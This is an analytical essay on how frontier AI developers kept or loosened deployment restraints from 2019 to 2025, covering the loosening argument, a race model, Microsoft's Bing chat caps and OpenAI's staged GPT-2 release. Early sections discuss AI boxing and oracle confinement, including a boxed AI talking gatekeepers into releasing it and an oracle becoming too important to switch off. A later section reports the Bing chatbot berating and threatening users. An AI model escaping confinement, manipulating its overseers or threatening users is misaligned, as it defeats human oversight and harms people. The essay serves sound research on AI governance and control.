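# Deployment restraints that frontier AI developers kept, 2019 to 2025

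## The prediction that operators would loosen the restraints on useful AI

Deployment restraints are limits that an AI developer sets on a system's release, use or capabilities when it could offer the system more freely. A company may release a model in stages, leave out a feature it has already built, limit access to approved customers, promise to halt if tests reveal a dangerous ability, or bar its own staff from certain uses. The most important cases come from frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Between 2019 and 2025, these included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta.

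How much a developer can restrain the use of a trained model depends on who holds its weights, the very long list of numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer, so a company that publishes the weights gives up nearly all later control over their use. If it keeps the weights, it runs the model on its own machines, and customers send requests over the internet through a chat page or a programming interface (API) that other companies build into their software. The company can then read the requests, refuse some of them, change the model overnight and close accounts.

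Commercial pressure is the revenue, customers or market position that a developer gives up by keeping a restraint. Restraints usually involve some such loss, since a customer whom the developer turns away may go to a rival, and an unreleased feature earns nothing. The loosening argument in AI safety is that whoever runs a useful AI system will sooner or later give in to this pressure and remove the limits on it, because limits cost money and rivals do without them. Researchers developed the argument in the 2010s, when they were thinking about machines that nobody had built yet, and it began as a reply to a proposal for confining such machines.

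### Boxes and oracles

The proposal had two forms, "boxing" and the "oracle". *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the safety ideas of the time, describes boxing as confining an artificial general intelligence (AGI) to one environment and limiting its access to the outside world. An AGI is a machine that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. An oracle is a system that only answers questions.

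*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, an early paper from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, describes how developers could restrain an oracle. They could put the machine in a Faraday cage, give it no moving parts, bury it in a concrete bunker and surround it with explosives that a gatekeeper can set off. They could limit its answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", which leaves it little room to persuade anyone. They could reset it after each run, or ask several differently built oracles the same question, keep them from communicating with each other, and compare their answers. They could also check a random sample of answers, chosen only after the oracle has given them.

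The Oxford paper justifies the effort of confining an oracle by arguing that an oracle is easier to specify than a safe AI that acts freely. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each give an autonomous AI different values, but they would all want an oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately.

Most of the doubts in this literature concerned escape. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had played a boxed AI against five volunteers who stood to gain ten dollars if they refused to let him out, and three released him. The Oxford researchers reasoned that a real oracle would argue far better than he did. But they also mentioned in passing that an oracle could be dangerous without persuading anyone, because it might become so important to the economy that nobody would dare to switch it off.

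### Why owners would open the box

Sotala and Yampolskiy discussed the owners' incentives separately. They observed that external constraints make an AGI less useful, since it could serve its creators better if it acted freely. They therefore thought it less likely that every developer would apply such constraints. They gave their reasons in a passage headed "Oracles are likely to be released".

Their main example was high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each trade. A firm whose staff read an oracle's advice before acting on it would lose to a firm that connected the same system directly to the market. They saw the same trend in weapons, where the US military wanted to move its operators from being "in the loop", where a human gives the order to fire, to being "on the loop", where a human watches and can interrupt.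 With some missile defences, the human's role had already shrunk to accepting or overriding the computer's plan within seconds. They concluded that autonomous systems are likely to take over in any field that combines high stakes, adversaries and a need for speed, and that a participant whose opponents hand over control may have little choice but to do the same.

Both examples come from fields where a moment's delay can decide the outcome, which limits how far they generalise. A company that sells a model for drafting letters or summarising contracts loses much less by having a person read the output first.

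Sotala, in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, a blog post of 2016, widened the argument beyond speed. He listed the reasons for which people might set a confined AI free on purpose, any one of which would be enough:

- Profit or competition. A business under a sufficiently capable AI could decide faster, handle more information and do without office politics, and competitors who kept humans in charge would fall behind.
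- Moral reasons. A designer might come to see the AI as something like a child, or think confinement wrong in itself.
- Confidence in its safety. Researchers may believe that their system is too weak to do harm, or that they have given it human values, and they may be right or wrong about either.
- Desperation. Here Sotala borrowed a point from James Miller: someone close to death, or on the losing side of a war, could rationally free a dangerous machine for a small chance of rescue.

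Two years later, in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala added criminal and terrorist motives. He also kept a case from his earlier work in which nobody releases the AI, but the formal restraint on it stops having any effect. A company's AI officially only gives advice, but the advice has never been wrong, and no manager will risk a job by going against it.

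The relevant reasons for a commercial developer to lift a limit are profit and confidence in the system's safety, and an outsider will have trouble telling them apart. A company that lifts a limit because its tests came out well and one that lifts it because customers were leaving will probably both announce that the system is now safe enough. Only the second case supports the loosening argument. If a developer sets a limit until it knows more and drops it after learning more, the restraint has served its purpose.

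Sotala later complained that the field had mostly ignored whether an AI's owners would want to keep it confined. He wrote that the papers by David Chalmers, by Yampolskiy, and by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined whether confinement could work, and left the impression that successful confinement would be enough. The complaint fits the Oxford paper on oracles fairly well, since its gatekeepers fail because the AI outwits them, never because they have a commercial motive to release it. Sotala and Yampolskiy still recommended cheap, ready-made confinement software as a first line of defence, especially for a project that reached AGI unexpectedly. They considered oracles a useful stepping stone but not a solution, because an owner can fairly easily turn one into a system that acts freely, and many people will have a reason to.

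### The economic case for agents

The essayist Gwern made the commercial side of the argument in more detail. He was arguing against a suggestion by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that advanced AI could stay a "tool". Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which works out which route scores best and displays it, and the user decides whether to drive it. An "agent" would do the same calculation and then act on the result.

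Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that the human overseer becomes the bottleneck. If the overseer accounts for half of the delay in a trading system's decisions, the system can never run more than twice as fast as it does now, however good the software becomes. Keeping a human involved therefore sacrifices more performance as the AI improves. He gave the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first grandmasters chose the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the programs did most of the playing and people picked among the moves they suggested. By his account, human errors, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games from about 2007.

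Gwern's second argument is that someone who insists on a tool would give up intelligence as well as convenience. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up, and each of these choices makes it better at answering questions. It can also just give answers without acting, so given enough experience to learn when acting does not help, it should do at least as well as the tool.

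He acknowledged that laws, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing at once "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". Permanent pressure does not make adoption inevitable, and the argument that operators would loosen the restraints depends on it being inevitable.

Gwern's essay has held up well as a forecast of what companies would want to sell. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a partisan page from If Anyone Builds It, which campaigns against superintelligent AI, agrees with Gwern that laboratories are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. However, the move to agents counts as loosening restraints only where a developer had previously limited what its system was allowed to do.

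In a post on the forum LessWrong that he has since marked as out of date, Steve Byrnes drew the opposite conclusion from Gwern's premises. He argued that somebody will be able to gain by building a stronger and less safe system than whatever safe design people settle on, so society will at some point have to agree on a limit and keep to it. In his view, the limit might as well be oracles, because outside auditors could at least try to check a rule like "output pixels onto a screen", while people would argue endlessly about whether an agent had "low impact". A commenter answered that a firm that had profited from years of upgrades would do everything in its power to argue that the next one was also permitted, especially if stopping would help a competitor. If both are right, developers should find it harder to reinterpret a precisely worded restraint than a vague one.

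### Four premises, and what would count against them

Nobody in this literature sets the loosening argument out as a proof, but it takes four premises to get from a useful AI system to an unrestrained one:

1. Usefulness: restraints make the system less useful.
2. Gain: the operator itself profits by dropping them.
3. Rivalry: competitors who drop them win out over those who do not.
4. No offset: nothing else the operator cares about outweighs that gain.

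The prediction depends on restraints making AI less useful to customers, which isn't the case when a restraint removes something hardly any of them wanted. Such a restraint can last for decades, and its survival would be very weak evidence about commercial pressure.

Dropping a restraint can make an AI more useful to others without benefiting its operator. Closed weights are the obvious example. Many outside companies and researchers would find a downloadable model more useful than a rented one, but a developer that lives by selling access would be giving away its product. Any restraint that a developer makes money by keeping is therefore evidence against the premise that operators gain by loosening restraints, though it is easily mistaken for self-denial.

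The rivalry premise would be weaker if a competitor offered the unrestrained version and took little business with it. It would also be weaker if the main rivals adopted the same limit, by imitation or agreement, because a developer that kept the limit would then not fall behind.

The no-offset premise is where the argument is most exposed, and the evidence against it is the hardest to come by. It would have to be a restraint that customers wanted gone, that would have brought in money, and that rivals had already dropped, and which the developer kept regardless. The next thing to ask would be what held it in place: the law, reputation, the staff, or fear of an accident. (The economics of why firms invest in safety at all is a separate subject.)

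The argument is hard to test because "sooner or later" has no date, so no restraint, however old, strictly refutes it. The best available test is to compare how long a restraint has lasted with the pace of a field in which last year's leading system is already out of date. A restraint that lasts through several generations of models and several rounds of competition is evidence against inevitability, though not proof.

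The other difficulty is that the prediction could be about at least one operator or about every operator. Sotala worried that one cautious group's success at containing its AI would help little if another group later released one on purpose. A single careless developer is enough for that to happen, so restraint by all the others does not refute the worry. The record of individual companies bears on the stronger claim, that each operator will eventually loosen its restraints. It is fair to test that claim against this record because Sotala expected the pressure to appear first while systems were still narrow and to grow as they became more general.

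### A race in numbers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a formal model of the rivalry premise, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity" and ranges from 0, when the team does not mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

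Suppose two teams, with µ = 1 and e = 1, both start at a safety level of 0.8, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If one team cuts its safety level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. A win is worth 0.8 and a loss nothing, so the expected gain is about 0.008. But in the half of cases in which the team would have won anyway, its project is now one percentage point more likely to end in disaster, an expected loss of 0.005. The gain is larger, so the team makes the cut, and the other team does the same for the same reason. As safety falls, a win becomes worth less because more wins end in disaster, and the gain and loss from a further cut become equal at s = 0.5.

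At that point neither team gains by changing its safety level, so the teams are in a Nash equilibrium, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team can expect a payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had kept full precautions. In general, the equilibrium safety level without information is µ/(en), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved two other cases. In one, each team knows its own capability only, and in the other everyone knows everyone's. At maximal enmity their formulas give these chances of disaster:

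| What teams know | Two teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 2 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Own capability | 67% | 33% | 83% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

A larger µ lowers the risk because skill matters more in the race and skimping on safety matters less. Adding teams raises the risk throughout the table, except at high µ when teams know only their own capability. At µ = 10 in that setting, the risk is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to win against more entrants. Lower enmity also reduces the risk a great deal. In the worked example, halving e to 0.5 brings both teams back to full precautions.

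The three researchers were surprised to find that knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Suppose the capabilities are public and stand at 0.9 and 0.6. The leader can adopt a safety level of at most 0.3, because that lowers its score to 0.6, which the follower would reach with no precautions. The chance of disaster is then 70%. A leader can be careful if it sees that its rival is far behind, but not if it sees that its rival is close. Teams that know nothing about capabilities don't react to a close rival because they can't tell that they have one.

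This model covers only the rivalry premise and gives no independent support to the other three. Armstrong and colleagues assume that precautions only slow a team down. Their model has no customers who might prefer the safer product, no courts and no regulators, so only fear of causing a disaster restrains a team. Even under these assumptions, the result is milder than the loosening argument, because how much competition erodes restraint depends on the model's parameters. Safety falls to zero only when skill hardly matters, and two teams with µ = 2 and no information take every precaution.

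Later models differ on whether shared danger can stop a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race however large the catastrophe, because a disaster that strikes both of them regardless of who causes it does not affect the choice between moving first and waiting. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that shared danger can stop a race. In their model, two profit-maximising firms continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster is possible whenever the more capable firm is ahead of what safety research can handle. Of their two patterns, racing and restraint, only racing is an equilibrium when that risk is low, both are when it is intermediate, and only restraint is when it is high. Under restraint, the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. The pause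 adds some safety because it stops the frontier in this model, and the firms can choose it without concern for anyone else.

Fudenberg and Koh also nearly reverse the earlier result about knowledge. They find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built until they deploy it, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other responds. The results probably differ because of timing. The teams in the 2013 model choose once and cannot respond to each other, so seeing a rival can only frighten them, whereas firms that interact repeatedly can make their own restraint depend on the other's. Frontier developers release models every few months and watch each other closely, which looks more like repeated interaction.

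Experimental evidence is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up 338 participants who chose between a safe step and an unsafe one in each round. The unsafe step paid more and moved the player 1.5 places instead of one, but it added to a private risk of a setback for players who won or tied. This risk was capped at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The experimenters predicted that the size of the risk and players' taste for risk would affect their choices, but the results supported neither prediction. Players were more likely to choose an unsafe step when their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also chose unsafe steps more often, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. All of these patterns come from exploratory work after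 the planned tests had failed, and participants in a game are a poor stand-in for a company with lawyers and a board. Still, the result suggests that unsafe behaviour spreads as competitors react to each other. More hopefully, players whose opponent had played safe were more likely to switch to safe play themselves.

### Sotala's concession

Sotala, who argues for the prediction, also gives the fullest acknowledgment that something might offset the gain. He grants that handing control to an AI exposes a company to large losses if the system malfunctions, and that this may hold back major, established firms. But he adds that startups have less to lose, so the big firms' caution gives them an opening to compete by accepting the risk.

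He cites Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million to a software glitch in 2012, as evidence that even large losses do not necessarily stop firms from relying on algorithms. Trading firms continued to entrust enormous sums to them. Gwern uses the same case to argue that no firm in that business could stay profitable with many humans in the loop, so such accidents are unavoidable. But Knight's loss was financial, and its whole business depended on speed. A developer that serves millions of people also risks other losses when its system misbehaves, such as the trust of its customers and the patience of legislators, and it can often give up one feature without giving up its business.

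The concession also leads to a prediction that doesn't follow from the original argument. Google and Meta already had huge businesses to protect when they began working on frontier AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic started as small laboratories and grew large. If Sotala is right that companies with less to lose can be more careless, the established companies should have kept their restraints longer than the newcomers did, and the newcomers should have become more careful as they had more to lose.

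## What counts as a restraint kept under commercial pressure

Companies limit their products for many reasons, and most of those limits are not evidence of whether a company gives in to commercial pressure. A limit counts as a restraint only if the developer chose it and could have done without it. Motive is not part of the definition, because outsiders can rarely establish it and a company usually has several at once.

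Some limits resemble restraints but do not count as restraints, and the hardest to tell apart is a delay because the product is not ready. A company that holds back a voice assistant because it mishears half of what people say is protecting its sales, and will release the assistant as soon as it works. Holding back a working assistant because of what people might do with it is a restraint. The distinction is less clear for chatbots, since a bot that insults its users is both faulty and potentially harmful.

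Limits caused by a shortage of computing power can also look like caution. Microsoft (2025) warned business customers using its Copilot assistant that access to some tools could vary during the day with available capacity, and offered priority to customers who bought the fuller licence. If customers can pay to avoid a limit, the company is probably rationing capacity.

A developer that obeys a legal ban shows that the law works, but not how it would behave if it were free to choose. A developer that holds back because it fears a future law or a lawsuit still has a choice, so its restraint counts, though the fear partly explains it.

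Finally, a developer can announce that its model is too dangerous to release. The announcement advertises the model without requiring the developer to give anything up. It describes a restraint only if the model exists, can do roughly what the company claims, and is withheld from people who would otherwise use it. A developer that does withhold such a model is restraining itself, even if it enjoys the publicity.

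### Five tests and four outcomes

For a restraint to count as kept under commercial pressure, it has to pass five tests:

1. The capability existed. The developer had it working well enough to offer, as shown by a demonstration, an earlier release or published test results.
2. Customers wanted it. They asked for it, complained about its absence, found ways around the limit or bought a substitute.
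3. A rival sold it or could have. If nobody else can build the thing, disappointed customers have nowhere to go.
4. The law did not already forbid it.
5. The restraint outlasted the rival's offer. It stayed in force after customers could get the same thing elsewhere, for long enough that the developer stood to lose business.

Capability, demand, competition and legality together establish that a developer was under pressure, but only what it did afterwards shows whether it resisted. A company that holds a feature back while nobody else sells it, then launches its own version a month after a rival does, was waiting for someone else to go first. No exact number of months separates waiting from resisting, but holding back for one further generation of models after a rival's launch seems a reasonable minimum. If no rival ever offers the feature, this last test can't be applied, and the restraint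 has faced only the weaker pressure of a possible competitor.

A restraint can have four outcomes, including being kept and ending as planned. It is kept if it still has its original effect at the end of the period. A rule that stays on paper while the company grants exceptions to everyone who asks does not count as kept. A restraint ends as planned if the developer said beforehand what would end it, such as a date, a review or a test result, and lifted it when that happened. OpenAI's restraint on releasing its language model GPT-2 in 2019, for example, had a planned end.

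A developer replaces a restraint with a narrower one if it lifts the broad limit but keeps a limit on the dangerous part, for example by opening a tool to everyone while still refusing certain requests. It drops a restraint if it removes the limit without meeting a condition set in advance or putting anything comparable in its place. It also drops a restraint if it raises a limit step by step until the limit no longer affects anyone.

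A dropped restraint supports the argument that developers loosen restraints under commercial pressure, while one that ended as planned is weak evidence either way. A restraint replaced by a narrower one is harder to judge, because the answer depends on whether the new limit still covers the original danger. Developers have an obvious interest in describing a dropped restraint as a replaced one.

### The cap on Bing conversations

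Microsoft's cap on the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot is a good case for trying the tests, because the company published the numbers as it changed them. Microsoft opened a preview of the chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, in early February 2023. It set no limit on conversation length at first, according to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*. Some sessions lasted two hours. *Microsoft Fiddles with Bing AI Chat Limits Again*, a commentary on the technology site Thurrott, says the bot berated customers, gave out misinformation and threatened some users.

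Microsoft traced the trouble to long sessions in *The new Bing & Edge*, a 15 February post on the first week of testing. After 15 or more questions, the bot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers outside its intended tone. Microsoft believed the model lost track of which question it was answering and sometimes copied the user's tone.

Two days later, Microsoft capped chats at five turns per conversation and 50 turns a day. A turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new topic, and the bot lost the context of the old one. In the post announcing the caps, Microsoft also promised to "explore expanding the caps" as feedback came in.

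Microsoft began raising Bing Chat's limits on 21 February 2023, starting with six turns per conversation. It wrote that many users wanted longer chats back and that it intended to restore them responsibly. Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* covers the next increase, and Huculak (2023), in *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits*, lists three more in March. Microsoft announced a limit of 30 turns in its *Bing Preview Release Notes*, and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* dates that change to 1 June.

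| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, early February | No limit | No limit |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 14 March | 15 | 150 |
| 27 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft raised the original cap after four days, and within 25 days it again allowed conversations of 15 turns, the length at which it had reported trouble in February. In the meantime, in early March, it had let users choose between a precise, a balanced and a creative tone, and had reported fixing some behaviour that made the bot seem defensive or adversarial. But in its posts of February and early March, Microsoft did not set any test that the bot had to pass before the next increase.

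The cap then lost its original purpose. In September 2023, Mikhail Parakhin, a senior Microsoft executive, wrote that "nobody hits 30" and that the limit was by then "more of a bot throttling mechanism", according to Search Engine Roundtable. Microsoft renamed the chatbot Copilot that November. It lifted the daily limit for free users in January 2024, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft lifts free Copilot daily limit* (2024). On 2 April 2024, it removed both the daily and per-conversation limits for paying business customers. The per-conversation limit had apparently been removed from the free version too by October, when a user posting as Chobitsu (2024) complained of an error after about 10,000 messages in one chat.

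The cap easily passes the capability test, because Microsoft had offered unlimited conversations for more than a week before imposing it. It also passes the demand test, though only a small share of users may have cared about it. MediaPost's *15% Of Bing AI Chatbot Sessions Intended To Generate New Content* (March 2023) reports an average of about three chats per session.

OpenAI's ChatGPT was a competitor, although Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI. It had been open to the public since November 2022 and allowed much longer conversations. Microsoft badly wanted users. At the launch, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, called search the "largest category" of software, according to Microsoft, and in March a vice president conceded that Bing was a "small, low, single digit share player". No law limited the length of chatbot conversations. The cap fails only the last test, because ChatGPT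 was already available when Microsoft introduced the cap, and Microsoft began raising it within days.

The cap meets the definition of a restraint because Microsoft could offer long conversations and had done so, and because customers wanted them back despite their faults. One could object that long conversations simply weren't ready, and Microsoft's own description is consistent with both readings. *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's paper on responsible AI, lists the cap among its measures against harm, next to the filters for violent and hateful content. But it describes the problem as answers that are "repetitive, unhelpful, or inconsistent with new Bing's intended tone", which sounds like a quality defect.

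The best label for the outcome is "dropped". Microsoft said from the first day that it might raise the cap, but an intention to loosen a limit counts as a planned end only if the developer also says when or on what evidence it will do so. "Replaced by a narrower restraint" would be fairer if the changes to the bot's tone served the same purpose as the cap. They may have, but Microsoft did not publish a comparison that would show whether they did.

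The case gives the loosening argument only modest support, since the cap affected few people and the danger was small. It fits badly with Sotala's suggestion that established firms will be more cautious than newcomers, because Microsoft was one of the largest companies in the world and loosened the cap within a week. However, Microsoft was the small challenger in search, with market share to win, so a company's position in a particular market may matter more than its overall size.

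### Limits of the evidence

Nearly all the evidence about the Bing cap comes from Microsoft, and most other restraints have the same problem, because the developer holds the usage data, runs the tests and writes the announcement. When Microsoft introduced the limit of five turns, it reported that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. That is not a measure of how many people wanted a sixth turn, and on that point Microsoft said only that "the vast majority" found their answers within five. The average of three chats per session is also a poor measure of demand, because for much of the period it covers, the cap cut off anyone who wanted to continue.

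Microsoft also wrote that internal testing would not typically turn up such long sessions. According to Thurrott, employees had raised concerns about the bot internally in November 2022. Both statements could be true if the concerns were not about long sessions, but outsiders cannot check this.

A more serious gap is that a company that builds something, decides against selling it and tells nobody leaves no public record. A company that lifts a restraint usually has a product to advertise, so the public record probably makes loosening look more common than it is. Some of the missing cases would fail the demand test anyway, since customers can't ask for a feature they have never heard of.

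There is a bias in the other direction too, because developers can remove a limit without announcing it. Microsoft (2024) still listed the turn cap among its safeguards in February 2024. The corresponding document from Microsoft (2026) mentions no cap, only that Copilot may remind people to take a break after a long conversation. A reader can guess from this that the cap was removed, but not when or why.

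Mixed motives make even a well-documented case ambiguous. A cap on conversations prevents strange answers, but it also saves computing power and keeps the company out of the news. If a restraint saves the developer money, its survival is weak evidence that the developer resisted pressure. The developer's decision to keep or drop a limit is most informative when the original danger is the only remaining reason to keep it, for example after computing becomes cheaper or the bad publicity fades.

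The period is also short for testing a claim that restraints will be dropped sooner or later. A restraint adopted in 2023 had been in place for at most three years by the end of 2025. If, for illustration, every restraint had a 20% chance of being dropped each year, about 33% would still be in force after five years and about 1% after twenty. Someone who looked only at the first five years might conclude that developers could resist the pressure, although nearly all the remaining restraints would later be dropped. Even so, a ten-year delay could matter a great deal if people used it to make the systems safer.

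A restraint that passes all five tests and lasts more than five years refutes the claim that operators always loosen their restraints within five years. The claim that operators usually loosen their restraints allows for exceptions, so one lasting restraint does not refute it. If 90% of restraints were dropped and each case were independent, a sample of ten would still include at least one that was kept about 65% of the time. Refuting the weaker claim would take a count of restraints kept and dropped, drawn from a sample that did not depend on what the developers chose to announce.

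## Releasing models in stages, or holding them back

A developer unsure whether a model is safe to publish can delay the decision. In a staged release, it publishes the model in planned steps, by model size or number of users, and reviews the effects of each step before the next. It can also withhold the whole model for months while it runs tests. Nearly all such delays end, so the argument that developers have loosened their restraints depends here on whether the developer had learned enough about the risks or was following a rival's launch.

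### GPT-2, February to November 2019

The best-documented staged release is that of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI introduced on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. A language model continues a user's text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes on 8 million web pages. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and could write a page or more of coherent prose. However, OpenAI estimated that only about half of its attempts were reasonable even on familiar subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

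OpenAI published the smallest GPT-2 model and held back the other three, along with the training code and the data. It worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, flood social media with abuse or automate spam. It called the decision an experiment and said it was unsure whether the decision was right. The next day, Howard (2019) pointed out in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that AI researchers normally shared their trained models.

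In its February post, OpenAI set no release schedule and promised only to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in a May update, when it published the second model and began sharing the two larger ones privately with research partners.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters of the newly released model | What OpenAI said would come next |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A public discussion of the strategy in six months |
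| May | 355 million | A fuller analysis at the six-month mark |
| August | 774 million | The full model in a few months, unless partners' findings or misuse changed the plan |
| November | 1.5 billion | Nothing further; this was the last step |

(OpenAI's early posts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, so both sets of figures are in circulation.)

### What OpenAI and its partners studied between releases

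OpenAI gave four research institutions access to the unreleased models: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's full report on the release, summarises the contract. Partners could use the model only for approved research, had to report on their progress every four weeks, and had to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

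Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain tested how credible the models' news stories were. OpenAI used each of the three larger models to generate 300 stories from the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray text such as advertisements, but nobody picked out the better stories. For each model, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

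The average credibility score was 6.07 for the model with 355 million parameters, 6.72 for the one with 774 million and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain expected it would be with more respondents. Of the full model's 200 readers, 19 gave full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter model. No respondent wrote that a machine might have produced the story.

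OpenAI cited the small gap between the two largest models as a reason to release the full one. But comparing each model only with the last one released can hide a large total increase made up of small steps. The full model scored only 0.19 points above the 774-million-parameter model, but 0.84 above the model that had been public since May.

To see what a determined group could do with GPT-2, researchers at Middlebury's centre on terrorism and extremism fine-tuned it, continuing its training on small, specialised sets of texts. They made separate versions using white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and had each one continue the prompt "The greatest danger facing the world today is". The results mostly kept to the vocabulary and arguments of their sources, with some lapses. One far-right version produced several lines attacking imperialism and Christianity before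 it returned to attacking Islam. Grover, an existing detector, recognised far less of the fine-tuned text than of ordinary GPT-2 output, although it still almost never mistook human writing for a machine's.

OpenAI built its own detector, which recognised about 95% of the full model's text. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and 1% of a million articles were machine-written, it would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 synthetic articles but also flag 49,500 human ones, so only about one in six flagged articles would be synthetic. If the detector were right 99.9% of the time on both kinds of text, about ten in eleven would be. In August OpenAI had said that a working system would need to be between 99.9% and 99.99% accurate, and in November it said that its detector was not good enough to use alone.

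OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, but most of them seemed to understand little about machine learning, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. The staff found no one writing code to misuse the model. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring reveals little about governments or sophisticated criminals, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. OpenAI's November summary, "no strong evidence of misuse", therefore applies mainly to amateurs.

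Some of these results were reasons for caution. The extremism tests showed that a form of misuse was feasible, and OpenAI wrote in August that its partners' research on credibility made it generally more cautious. In that research, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although some of the GPT-2 articles were hand-picked. OpenAI still published the 774-million-parameter model in the same announcement, evidently giving more weight to how little each step added and how easily others could build the same thing.

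### The copies and the critics

OpenAI wrote in February that some researchers could reproduce its results and that its release strategy would limit how many did so at first. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced them.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was among those who built copies of GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated spending about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros, with most of the computing power lent by a Google research programme. He intended to publish his model on 1 July 2019 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but changed his mind after discussions with other researchers. In his *Addendum*, he explained that even an imperfect copy might save someone much of the work of building a stronger one, and that publishing it would undermine his message.

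Six months into OpenAI's delay, and days after its August release, a group at Brown University published the weights of a model with 1.5 billion parameters (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, *OpenGPT-2*). Two master's students with no experience in language modelling had built it with about $50,000 of cloud computing. On most test texts, it predicted words about as well as OpenAI's original. The group argued that secrecy offered little protection because so many people could do the same, and that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. OpenAI's delay could prevent the spread of such a model only while everyone else able to build one also waited.

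Other laboratories did follow OpenAI's example. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their text generator, Grover, in stages. Hugging Face, which develops language software, kept some of its models private, and the startup AI21 Labs published only a version of its model about as large as those already available. This imitation counts against the rivalry premise, but it came mostly from research groups with little to sell.

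Many researchers thought the delay was a publicity stunt. Howard said that academics who study language reacted mostly negatively, claiming that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI held it back only to get media attention. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, and others called the decision a fear-mongering PR tactic. The digital-rights group EFF complained that OpenAI had shown the full model to a few journalists before publishing its research. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, said in a complaint reproduced by The Next Web that he knew of no researchers who had been given the same access. People who worked on AI policy were mostly positive about the decision, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, even if they did not consider this model very risky.

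The delay was a restraint, whatever else OpenAI gained from it, because the model existed, the copies confirmed roughly what it could do, and people who wanted to use it could not get it from OpenAI for nine months. OpenAI also got publicity, and very likely wanted it, since it gave reporters early access.

### Why GPT-2 is weak evidence

OpenAI released the full model on 5 November 2019. By then other developers had published larger ones, such as Salesforce's CTRL, so further delay could do little to protect anyone. OpenAI said it had continued with its original plan so that the research community would have an example of a complete staged release. It had no such plan in February, but in August it had stated the next step and what could stop it. It took that step after it judged that neither its partners' findings nor the misuse it could see gave it reason to stop.

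The GPT-2 release is therefore best described as a delay that ended as planned, although OpenAI made the plan along the way. OpenAI waited about ten weeks after the Brown copy appeared in August, so it was not just waiting for someone else to publish first, and competitors did not simply force the release.

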